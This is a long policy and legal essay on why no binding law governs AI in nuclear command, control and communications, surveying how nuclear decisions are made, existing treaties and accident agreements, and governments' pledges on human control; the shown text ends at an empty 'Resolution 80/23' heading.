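# Why there is no law on AI in nuclear warfare, and what a workable one would need

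## How nuclear decisions are made, where AI enters, and what makes a rule law

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and software through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Nine states run such systems. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and are often called the P5. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering these systems, or at least the systems around them. Most of the nine governments have said in some form that humans will keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty contains that promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons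 Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

AI here covers two different kinds of software. Rule-based programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Machine-learning systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, find patterns in data and store what they learn as a vast set of numbers. People usually cannot work out from those numbers why a system gave a particular answer. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, points out that rule-based software has been in NC3 since the Cold War and is a poor guide to how the newer systems would behave there. A claim that AI is already in nuclear command could therefore refer to either kind.

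### The stages of a nuclear decision

The American system is the best documented. Other states have different systems and publish much less about them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the American system through an imagined Russian first strike. American planners require that the weapons always work when the President orders their use and never work without that order, a pair of requirements they call "always/never".

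Detection comes first. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars look for the missile in flight. Any one sensor can be wrong, so officials can't have much confidence in a warning until independent sources support it. Software has done part of this work for half a century. American satellites of the 1970s automatically recognized infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated. The newer tools are mostly at the trial stage. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered conditions, and the military is exploring whether AI could help distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight.

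A signal becomes a warning when officers bring it to a conference call. Hays describes a series of these scripted calls over secure lines. The early calls assess the sensor data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response. The main proposal for this stage is data fusion, in which software combines radar, satellite and intelligence reports into one picture faster than people can. Hays thinks good fusion software could make warnings clearer, leaving more time for more people to confer. He also sees a risk that faster processing will bypass the sensors that should corroborate the first report.

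One real case to test this proposal against is the false alarm of November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and the result looked like an attack. Officials held a threat assessment conference and went no further. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond that data to catch the mistake. The argument is weaker for a system that can draw on other information, such as a record of which tapes are running, but its designer would have had to foresee that particular mistake.

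Consultation with the President is short. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research body, he would join an emergency call with the Defense Secretary and senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to hear their assessment and his options. He might also consult allies if the crisis allowed. The President alone makes the decision. General Mark Milley, then Chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

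AI could enter this conversation as decision support, meaning software that helps a human decide by filtering, ranking or summarising information, or by recommending options. Hays imagines something like a war game in near real time, with the software modelling how an adversary might react to each American move. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making. He was stating an intention, which does not show that any such system is running.

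Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. He identifies himself with codes from a card he carries, then picks a prepared plan or, if there is time, asks Strategic Command for an alternative. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, though officers who doubt that an order is lawful may consult him, and he may then change it. A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. After subtracting the time needed for detection, conferences and transmission, some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide.

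That figure assumes he wants to launch before the incoming warheads land, a policy called "launch on warning" or "launch under attack". He could also wait, because some bombers and missile submarines would probably survive. Neighbouring countries have less time. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that, during the May 2025 conflict with India, the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Lin knows of no serious proposal to give the launch decision to a computer. If AI affects this stage, it will do so through earlier stages, by changing what the leader sees and how long he has to consider it.

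Once the President decides, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn the decision into Emergency Action Messages, short encrypted codes that they send by several radio and satellite routes at once, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. Most proposals for AI at this stage aim to make communications more resilient. For example, software could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages automatically. Hays rates this as a medium risk because the rerouting might leave out someone who should be part of the decision. Saltini found that Russian experts have gone further and discussed using AI to transmit launch orders semi-automatically.

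Execution is the most deliberately slow part. Crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people have to act, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks designed to add friction by opening only to an authorised code. Both superpowers automated missile targeting and guidance during the Cold War, so software has a long documented role here too. Newer proposals would use AI to authenticate orders or spot anomalies in a weapon's status. Once the order has been carried out, commanders can still recall a bomber but not a land-based missile.

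Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this has already happened with machine learning. Lin wrote in 2025 that it is not publicly known how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Yet the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes integration into nuclear systems as already under way, without the safety frameworks to manage it. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 also ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). These accounts can all be true if AI has so far spread through maintenance,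 intelligence and communications but stayed out of the decision itself. Outsiders cannot confirm that it has, which makes its use harder to regulate.

### Petrov and the loop

People who argue for keeping humans in this sequence usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly believed that the alarm was false and took the risk of not alerting his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people have someone like him in mind when they ask for a "human in the loop".

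One lucky case does not prove that people are reliable, and a different officer might have passed the alarm on. But Petrov was free to disbelieve the machine. An official who has only a computer's conclusion and a few minutes to act on it is in a much weaker position than he was.

The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about conventional weapons. In a 2012 definition, the US Defense Department applied it to systems that need "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". More generally, a human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action, and on the loop when the system acts by itself unless a person intervenes. Humans are out of the loop when they have no part in the action. In NC3, the President is in the loop if a program prepares a launch message but cannot send it without his codes. An operator is on the loop if a program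 reroutes messages by itself while the operator watches and can stop it.

These labels describe who can start or stop an action, not how much that person knows. Lin gives the example of a chain that is fully automated from the satellites to the confident recommendation the leader receives. The leader is still technically in the loop. Officials also use the words loosely. US Air Force and Space Force officials told The War Zone, for *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, that humans would always need to be "in or at least on the loop". The official American pledge is to keep a human "in" the loop for every action critical to the President's decision, which means that a human must approve the action, whereas a human "on" the loop can only stop it.

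### Principles, promises and law

A rule on AI in nuclear decisions could be, in increasing order of strength, an ethical principle, a political commitment or a law. An ethical principle is a view about what people ought to do. Philosophers, generals and companies can all hold that humans should decide on nuclear use without taking on an obligation to anyone. A political commitment is a promise that a state makes publicly without intending to create a legal obligation. Presidents Biden and Xi made a promise of roughly this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that breaks such a promise loses trust, and others may protest or retaliate politically, but they have no legal claim.

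A binding rule depends on states' consent to be bound. They most commonly give it through a treaty, which the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines, in essence, as a written agreement between states under international law. An agreement with any title, including "protocol" or "memorandum", can be a treaty if the states meant it to bind them. Drafters usually signal this intent with "shall", where a political text would use "should" or "will". The parties must carry out the treaty in good faith, and a state that fails to do so is responsible for the breach and must end it and repair the damage. Custom can also bind states where they generally follow a practice and accept it as law.

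A rule can be binding without being workable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty, but its drafters included no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to it. A workable legal instrument needs five parts: a defined object, a stated duty, named parties, a way to check compliance, and a consequence for breach.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had all of them. Its object was ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The duty was to destroy them and never have them again. The parties were the United States and the Soviet Union, whose inspectors visited each other's missile sites to check compliance. The consequences were limited. A party could bring complaints to a commission or withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.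 Even a well-made arms control treaty may therefore offer the injured party little recourse other than withdrawal.

Now take the sentence "humans must decide". As an ethical principle it is complete, and hardly anyone disagrees with it. A lawyer who had to make a treaty article out of it would still need to add quite a lot:

- The decisions it covers. The launch order is the obvious one, but officers also decide whether an alarm is real, and planners decide which options the President will see. The lawyer has to list the ones that count, and then define the software. A ban on "AI" in early warning, with no definition, might catch the plume-recognition programs of the 1970s and put some parties in breach on the first day.
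- What deciding involves. It could mean approving a recommendation, or it could mean having the authority, information and time to reject one. Russia has already opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, on the ground that international law has no clear definition of them.
- Who owes the duty, and whose decision satisfies it. Humanity cannot sign a treaty, so the duty has to fall on particular states, and the text has to identify the officials who may decide for them. This is harder than it sounds. A British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communication is lost. A human has certainly decided something there, possibly years before the event and without knowing anything about it.
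- Some way for the other parties to know. Lin doubts that there is one, since inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily.
- What follows a breach: who may complain, to which body, and what the offender then has to do. The worst possible breach of this rule is a nuclear war that no human chose, after which there may be nobody left to bring a claim. So the consequence has to attach to something earlier and smaller, such as installing a forbidden program or turning an inspector away.

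## What existing international law already requires, and where it runs out

A state that puts AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) already has legal duties under several older bodies of law on nuclear weapons or weapons in general, though none were written with AI in mind. Some apply only when a government fires a nuclear weapon or threatens to, and others bind only countries that have no nuclear weapons. A few come close to regulating the software itself.

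### The Charter and the 1996 opinion

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence against an armed attack, which must be necessary and proportionate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, applied these rules to nuclear weapons in an advisory opinion for the General Assembly. Advisory opinions are not binding, but lawyers treat this one as the leading statement of the law. The Court held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and that the Charter neither permits nor forbids nuclear weapons as such.

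The judges split seven to seven on the law of armed conflict, and the President's casting vote decided the answer. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break that law, but it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (Crawford, 2026), which surveys the law relevant to NC3, goes a little further than the Court and concludes that customary law probably does not ban nuclear use in that case.

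For AI, the self-defence rule matters most when a warning is wrong. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), point out that the rules on self-defence, necessity and proportionality still apply when a state uses AI decision support. If data-fusion software reports an armed attack that is not happening and the President launches in reply, the launch may be unlawful even if the President acted in good faith. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, between Iran and the United States, the ICJ required the state claiming self-defence to show that it had been attacked, and called the test of necessity "strict and objective". On that approach, an honest belief that an attack was under way would not make the launch lawful.

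Some lawyers would excuse a mistake that was honest and reasonable, but the ICJ has never ruled on a case like this one. If those lawyers are right, the quality of the software matters legally. A state that had never tested it properly, or had stopped checking its output against independent sensors, could hardly call its mistake reasonable.

A state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use, and how much force is lawful depends on the attack. A government that announced a system to fire its whole arsenal at any detected launch would be promising a response before it could know whether that response was proportionate. This seems a fairly strong argument against a fully automatic launch system, but it hardly applies to the decision-support tools that officials actually discuss.

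The UN Charter regulates launching nuclear weapons and threatening to launch them, but has no rule about which sensors or programs a state may rely on. A government could therefore run a reckless warning system for decades without breaching the Charter.

### Targets, civilians and time

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how states fight, whoever started the war. The nuclear powers that appeared before the International Court of Justice in 1996 did not dispute that it applies to nuclear weapons. The law's rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to call the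 attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

In NC3 these duties fall mainly on planners, long before any crisis. An American President normally picks a prepared plan, so someone else has already chosen the targets and estimated the deaths. If software does part of that work, the planners still have to verify it. They would need to know the source and age of the target data, and whether the casualty model includes fire and fallout. Crawford wants legal advisers involved at every stage, and wants each state's NC3 documents to explain how planners assess civilian harm and how commanders can suspend a strike. Commanders cannot recall land-based missiles, so precautions have to come before launch, and software that shortens the decision leaves less time for them.

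The standard requires less when there is less time. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and a leader with six minutes can check very little. One could argue that a government that built a system with so little time to decide should not be held to a lower standard because of it, but the text of the rule doesn't settle this.

Existing law also has a gap on early warning. Missile silos are military objectives, so a President who fires at them because of a false alarm might still satisfy the rule of distinction, since precautions concern whether the target is military, not whether the alarm was real. The false alarm falls under the UN Charter, which applies only when somebody launches.

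### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions looks more promising because it applies in peacetime, while engineers can still change the system. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

China, France, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to the Protocol. The other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States, are not. Britain and France ratified it with statements that its new rules do not regulate nuclear weapons. Their lawyers could argue that Article 36 is one of those new rules, and that software serving only nuclear forces therefore needs no review. That argument would be harder to make for a radar network or data-fusion program that also serves conventional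 defence.

Article 36 might bind the other four as customary law. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, and an 1868 declaration already contained a similar duty. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, doubts that this is enough to establish a customary duty. Fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The practice of states outside the Protocol carries particular weight, and it counts against such a duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has told other governments that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not accept a duty to conduct them.

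Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, whose first article requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. He argues that a state cannot do so without checking a weapon before fielding it. All nine nuclear-armed states are parties to the Conventions, so by his argument all nine have at least this duty. But the check would come late and would cover only humanitarian law.

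Lawyers also disagree about whether warning or decision-support software is a weapon, means or method, since the Protocol does not define those terms. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and many states include integral parts of the weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, count a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system. Missile guidance software would easily meet that test.

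"Means" of warfare is a looser term. Buchan adopts a common definition that covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He applies it to three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, Gospel marks buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Humans make the final targeting decisions, but Buchan concludes that all three systems are means of warfare because they inform those decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare.

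By this reasoning, a program that proposes nuclear targets or ranks strike options for a President needs a review even if a human makes the final decision. It is less clear whether early-warning software needs one. A fusion program chooses no targets, and a government could describe it as purely defensive. The answer probably depends on the state's plans. If leaders intend to launch on warning, the warning sets the attack in motion, so the software's effect on offensive capability seems about as direct as it could be. The software matters less if they plan to absorb a first strike before responding. American policy does not address this question because it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare.

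In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja argue that too much attention to these labels makes reviews less useful. They favour asking what an AI system does and whether any international rule regulates that function. A review of warning software would then cover the UN Charter's rules on self-defence, which a reviewer thinking only about targeting would miss. The advice is sensible, but a state reluctant to review its nuclear software can reply that Article 36 does not require such a broad review.

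Software can also change after its review. Buchan would require a new review after a material change, such as turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that pursues an enemy on the enemy's networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Retraining a warning model on data from a new satellite could be a routine update or a material change, and engineers may not know which until they have tested the retrained model.

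Even a thorough review might not achieve much here, because reviewers have to judge the software against existing rules. No general rule requires a human to decide on nuclear use, and none sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a warning system can be unreliable without being illegal. Reviewers can attach conditions, and Buchan mentions some that would suit NC3, such as direct human control at all times or use only in stable and predictable environments. But a nuclear crisis is neither stable nor predictable, and engineers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack to train or test the software on.

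States also tend to keep their reviews secret. Goussac and Liivoja recall that some governments drafting the Protocol proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea did not win wide support, so each state reviews its own software and need not show the result to anyone.

### The nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mostly covers who may have nuclear weapons and has almost nothing on how their owners should run them. Article I does forbid the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". The argument that a state transfers control by giving launch authority to a computer is weak if the state runs the software itself, since a program is equipment and not a recipient. It would be stronger if a private company hosted the program and could alter it, but no government is known to have proposed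 that for launch decisions.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that they must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. A diplomat could present limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a step towards disarmament, but could not derive those limits from Article VI. Moreover, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

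The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could have agreed on something about AI at their 2026 review conference. Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks, but on May 22 the conference president announced that they could not agree even on an eight-page draft (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). By the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the drafters had removed or weakened passages on no first use and on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. The draft still included general wording on reducing strategic risk.

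The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, forbids its parties to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, so a party could not lawfully operate NC3 for weapons of its own, with or without AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty's text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for an international authority to verify the elimination of nuclear-weapons programmes, but it has no procedure for checking the command software of a state that keeps its weapons.

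The TPNW may matter more to suppliers. Its parties must not assist anyone in a prohibited activity, and they must prevent such activity by people or on territory under their control. A member state that let a local company sell targeting software for another country's nuclear forces would arguably break both duties. The TPNW is perhaps the only nuclear treaty that could restrict the AI industry in this way.

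The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took place in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). AI seems to have been a side issue. Perera's blog analysis, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (2026), reports that the parties flagged the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and made their 15-member Scientific Advisory Group permanent. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's rejection of nuclear deterrence but does not mention AI. A warning from this conference does not bind the states that have NC3, because none of them has joined the treaty.

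Five regional treaties set up nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each has a protocol in which the P5 can promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All of the P5 have ratified the protocol for Latin America and the Caribbean, with some reservations. A state bound by such a promise would have to make sure software drawing up strike options left those countries out.

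Otherwise, the zones do not restrict NC3. Australia belongs to the South Pacific zone but hosts a station at Pine Gap that relays data from American early-warning satellites, and a transmitter at North West Cape that can reach submerged submarines. Neither breaches the treaty, because its prohibitions concern nuclear explosive devices, and its definition of such a device excludes even a missile that can be separated from its warhead.

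### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The main international talks on AI in weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties may add protocols only on further categories of conventional weapons, so they would have to amend the convention itself before it could cover nuclear weapons. This limit was deliberate. The CCW grew out of the same 1970s negotiations as Additional Protocol I, and the nuclear powers took part on the understanding that nuclear weapons would be excluded.

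Keeping nuclear weapons out of the talks on autonomous weapons can have odd results. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead, may be the nearest thing to an autonomous nuclear weapon that any state has built. The talks don't cover it because of its warhead, but the same vehicle with a conventional warhead would be a natural subject for them.

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at the CCW conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

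Even a binding protocol would help with NC3 only indirectly. The talks centre on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, while most of the AI proposed for NC3 would advise a human. Still, if the experts define "meaningful human control" in a way that Russia accepts for drones, Russia will find it harder to reject the phrase as undefined for missiles.

### The accident agreements

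A few short bilateral agreements, mostly from the Cold War, address NC3 more directly than any of the large treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first, the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, on September 30, 1971. They were worried about technical malfunction and human failure, which are also the main worries about AI.

Article 1 requires each party to maintain and improve its organisational and technical arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Article 2 requires a party to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Article 3 requires the same notification if unidentified objects detected by warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications, could lead to war. Later articles require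 advance notice of some missile launches and provide for consultations.

The agreement has no end date and no withdrawal clause. Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, and neither government has announced that it considers the agreement over, so it appears to be in force.

There is a decent case that the duty to maintain safeguards already covers AI. The agreement is of unlimited duration and uses a general phrase, "technical arrangements". In 2009 the ICJ held, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over a river, that the meaning of general terms in such treaties can change over time. On that reading, an AI tool that spots a forged launch order would be one of the safeguards the agreement covers. A party that used AI to bypass a safeguard, for instance by letting a program open the electronic locks on its warheads without an authorised code, would be failing to maintain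 its existing arrangements.

However, each party need only act "as it deems necessary". Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* likewise summarises the pledge as taking the measures each party considers necessary. A party must still judge in good faith, so it could not knowingly dismantle its safeguards and call that an improvement. But if American officials sincerely believe that AI makes their warning system safer, Russia has almost no legal ground to challenge that judgement.

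Article 1 mentions only accidental and unauthorised use, so it also misses the case that worries people most, in which a President orders a launch because software wrongly indicates that an attack is under way. The launch is authorised, because the President has the authority to order it, and it is hard to call accidental, because he meant to do it. A Russian lawyer could argue that "accidental" should include mistakes, because the purpose of the agreement is to avert nuclear war. That reading is possible, but it goes against the ordinary meaning of the word.

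Article 3 fits false alarms better, but AI could weaken it without either side violating it. It requires each side to notify the other when its warning systems detect *unidentified* objects. Older systems leave officers with a puzzling signal, whereas a fusion program might label the same signal a missile with 97 per cent confidence. Officers who believed the label would no longer think they had anything unidentified to report, so they would be least likely to call Moscow when the program gave a wrong label with high confidence.

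France and Britain each made an agreement with the Soviet Union that includes a similar duty to maintain safeguards. The French one consists of two identical letters dated July 16, 1976, which the American Society of International Law reprinted as *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). Britain's followed in 1977. According to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary debates, an MP asked how nuclear powers would notify each other if one of them released a weapon by accident, and a defence minister cited Britain's agreement and the London–Moscow hotline.

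There is no public sign that Paris, London or Moscow has ended these agreements, though they seem to get little attention. The online treaty database record for UK Parliament's *Agreement on the prevention of Accidental Nuclear War* (1978) has blank fields for the dates of signature and entry into force. China and the United States have no comparable agreement.

India and Pakistan signed the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* in New Delhi on February 21, 2007. The preamble, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists each side's "Command and Control structures" among the national measures that guard against accidents, which helps the case for applying the agreement to NC3 software. Article 1 repeats the duty in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement to maintain and improve safeguards as each party deems necessary, but it covers only accidents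 and omits unauthorised use. It is therefore doubtful that the duty would cover a weakness that let a hacker trick a communications program into passing on a false launch order.

The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* requires each party to notify the other of an accident that could cause fallout across the border or have security implications for the other side. The parties may consult on how the agreement is working, but only if both want to. The Peace Agreements Database lists no enforcement mechanism for the agreement.

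The agreement may also have lapsed. It runs for five years at a time, and both governments must consent to each extension. They extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, this time until 2022, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017). No later extension appears to be public. On March 9, 2022, about two weeks after that term ended, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. The missile carried no warhead, so the duty to notify accidents "relating to nuclear weapons" probably would not have applied even if the agreement was still in force. Two nuclear-armed neighbours would still want such a rule to cover this kind of incident.

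### Duties that apply although no treaty mentions NC3

Crawford is right that no treaty mentions nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by name, but the 1971 agreement refers to missile-warning systems and their communications, and the 2007 agreement refers to command and control. The closest wording to a rule on human control is in a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, on maintaining "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems. Resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

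Crawford also stresses that international law applies to NC3 even though no treaty mentions it. Under customary law, a state must take reasonable steps to keep activities on its territory from harming other states, a duty called due diligence. She infers that nuclear-armed states have to minimise the risk of accidental or negligent launch, and perhaps to warn a country that a missile is heading for it by mistake. Due diligence may be the most useful general duty for AI, since it binds all nine nuclear-armed states and a government could breach it by installing untested software. But its content is vague, because the standard is what a reasonable government would do in the same situation, and nuclear-armed governments keep their practice secret.

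The law of neutrality also requires belligerents to take all feasible measures to keep harmful effects off the territory of countries that stay out of the war, so a program that recommends strikes would have to account for where the wind will carry the fallout. States must also train the people who handle nuclear weapons in the law of armed conflict, and under international criminal law those people have to refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

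This last duty assumes that a person receives the order. Many states require two people to act before a launch, but Crawford notes that no international law obliges them to. Russia and the United States would at least have to make any change consistent with their 1971 promise to maintain existing safeguards. Most of the other states could replace both officers with a program without breaking any rule written specifically to prevent this, and the program would have no duty to refuse an order.

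## What governments have promised, and whether it binds them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have promised human control over nuclear weapons or endorsed it as a principle. Their commitments differ, which matters because a state can only break a promise it made. The Arms Control Association's collection of the main texts includes nothing from Israel or North Korea.

### The pledges

In January 2021, a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This would have been a short and fairly clear promise about a single act. None of those states adopted that wording.

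Britain made the earliest pledge in June 2022. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however the country used AI in its strategic systems. Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This is still the most ambitious wording, because it covers the warnings and advice that inform a decision as well as the transmission of orders that follows it. The Biden administration repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in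 the loop".

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on the responsible military use of AI, which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The Blueprint repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly, except that it calls maintaining human control "especially crucial", whereas the three governments had committed themselves to it. About 60 states endorsed it, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

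When Presidents Biden and Xi met on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was the first time the leaders of two rival nuclear powers had jointly endorsed the idea, and no leaders appear to have made a comparable joint statement since. The statement is narrower than the one the United States made in 2022, because it covers only the decision itself and not the actions that inform it or carry it out.

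Pakistan and Russia both responded when the UN asked states for their views on military AI. Pakistan said it supports the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but in the same document it rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as undefined.

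China addressed the subject again in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" be under human control. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and China can decide which systems are relevant. In February 2026 India's Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control."

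Three governments then addressed the matter in their national reports to the 2026 NPT review conference. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when officials inform or carry out a presidential decision to start or stop nuclear use. The Trump administration had added "in all cases" to the 2022 wording and dropped "all actions critical to". The change could be read as widening the promise, because it no longer stops at critical actions, or as weakening it, because a single human somewhere in the process might now satisfy it. Russia reported, in an unofficial translation, that people's involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. France only referred to the commitment of August 2022. The conference ended without an agreed document, so these remained separate national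 statements.

| Government | What humans are to control | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Informing and executing the President's decisions (2022, 2026); the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | "retain – in all cases" |
| United Kingdom | The weapons, politically (June 2022); actions critical to informing and executing decisions (August 2022) | "we will ensure" |
| France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, noted again in 2026) | "maintain" |
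| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); "all relevant weapons systems" (2025) | "affirmed the need" |
| Russia | "The field of nuclear weapons" in general (2026) | "ensures" |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) | "will remain" |
| Pakistan | Decisions on nuclear employment | "supports" |
| Israel, North Korea | No pledge on the list | |

About the only thing all seven have in common is that a person should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

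### Resolution 80/23

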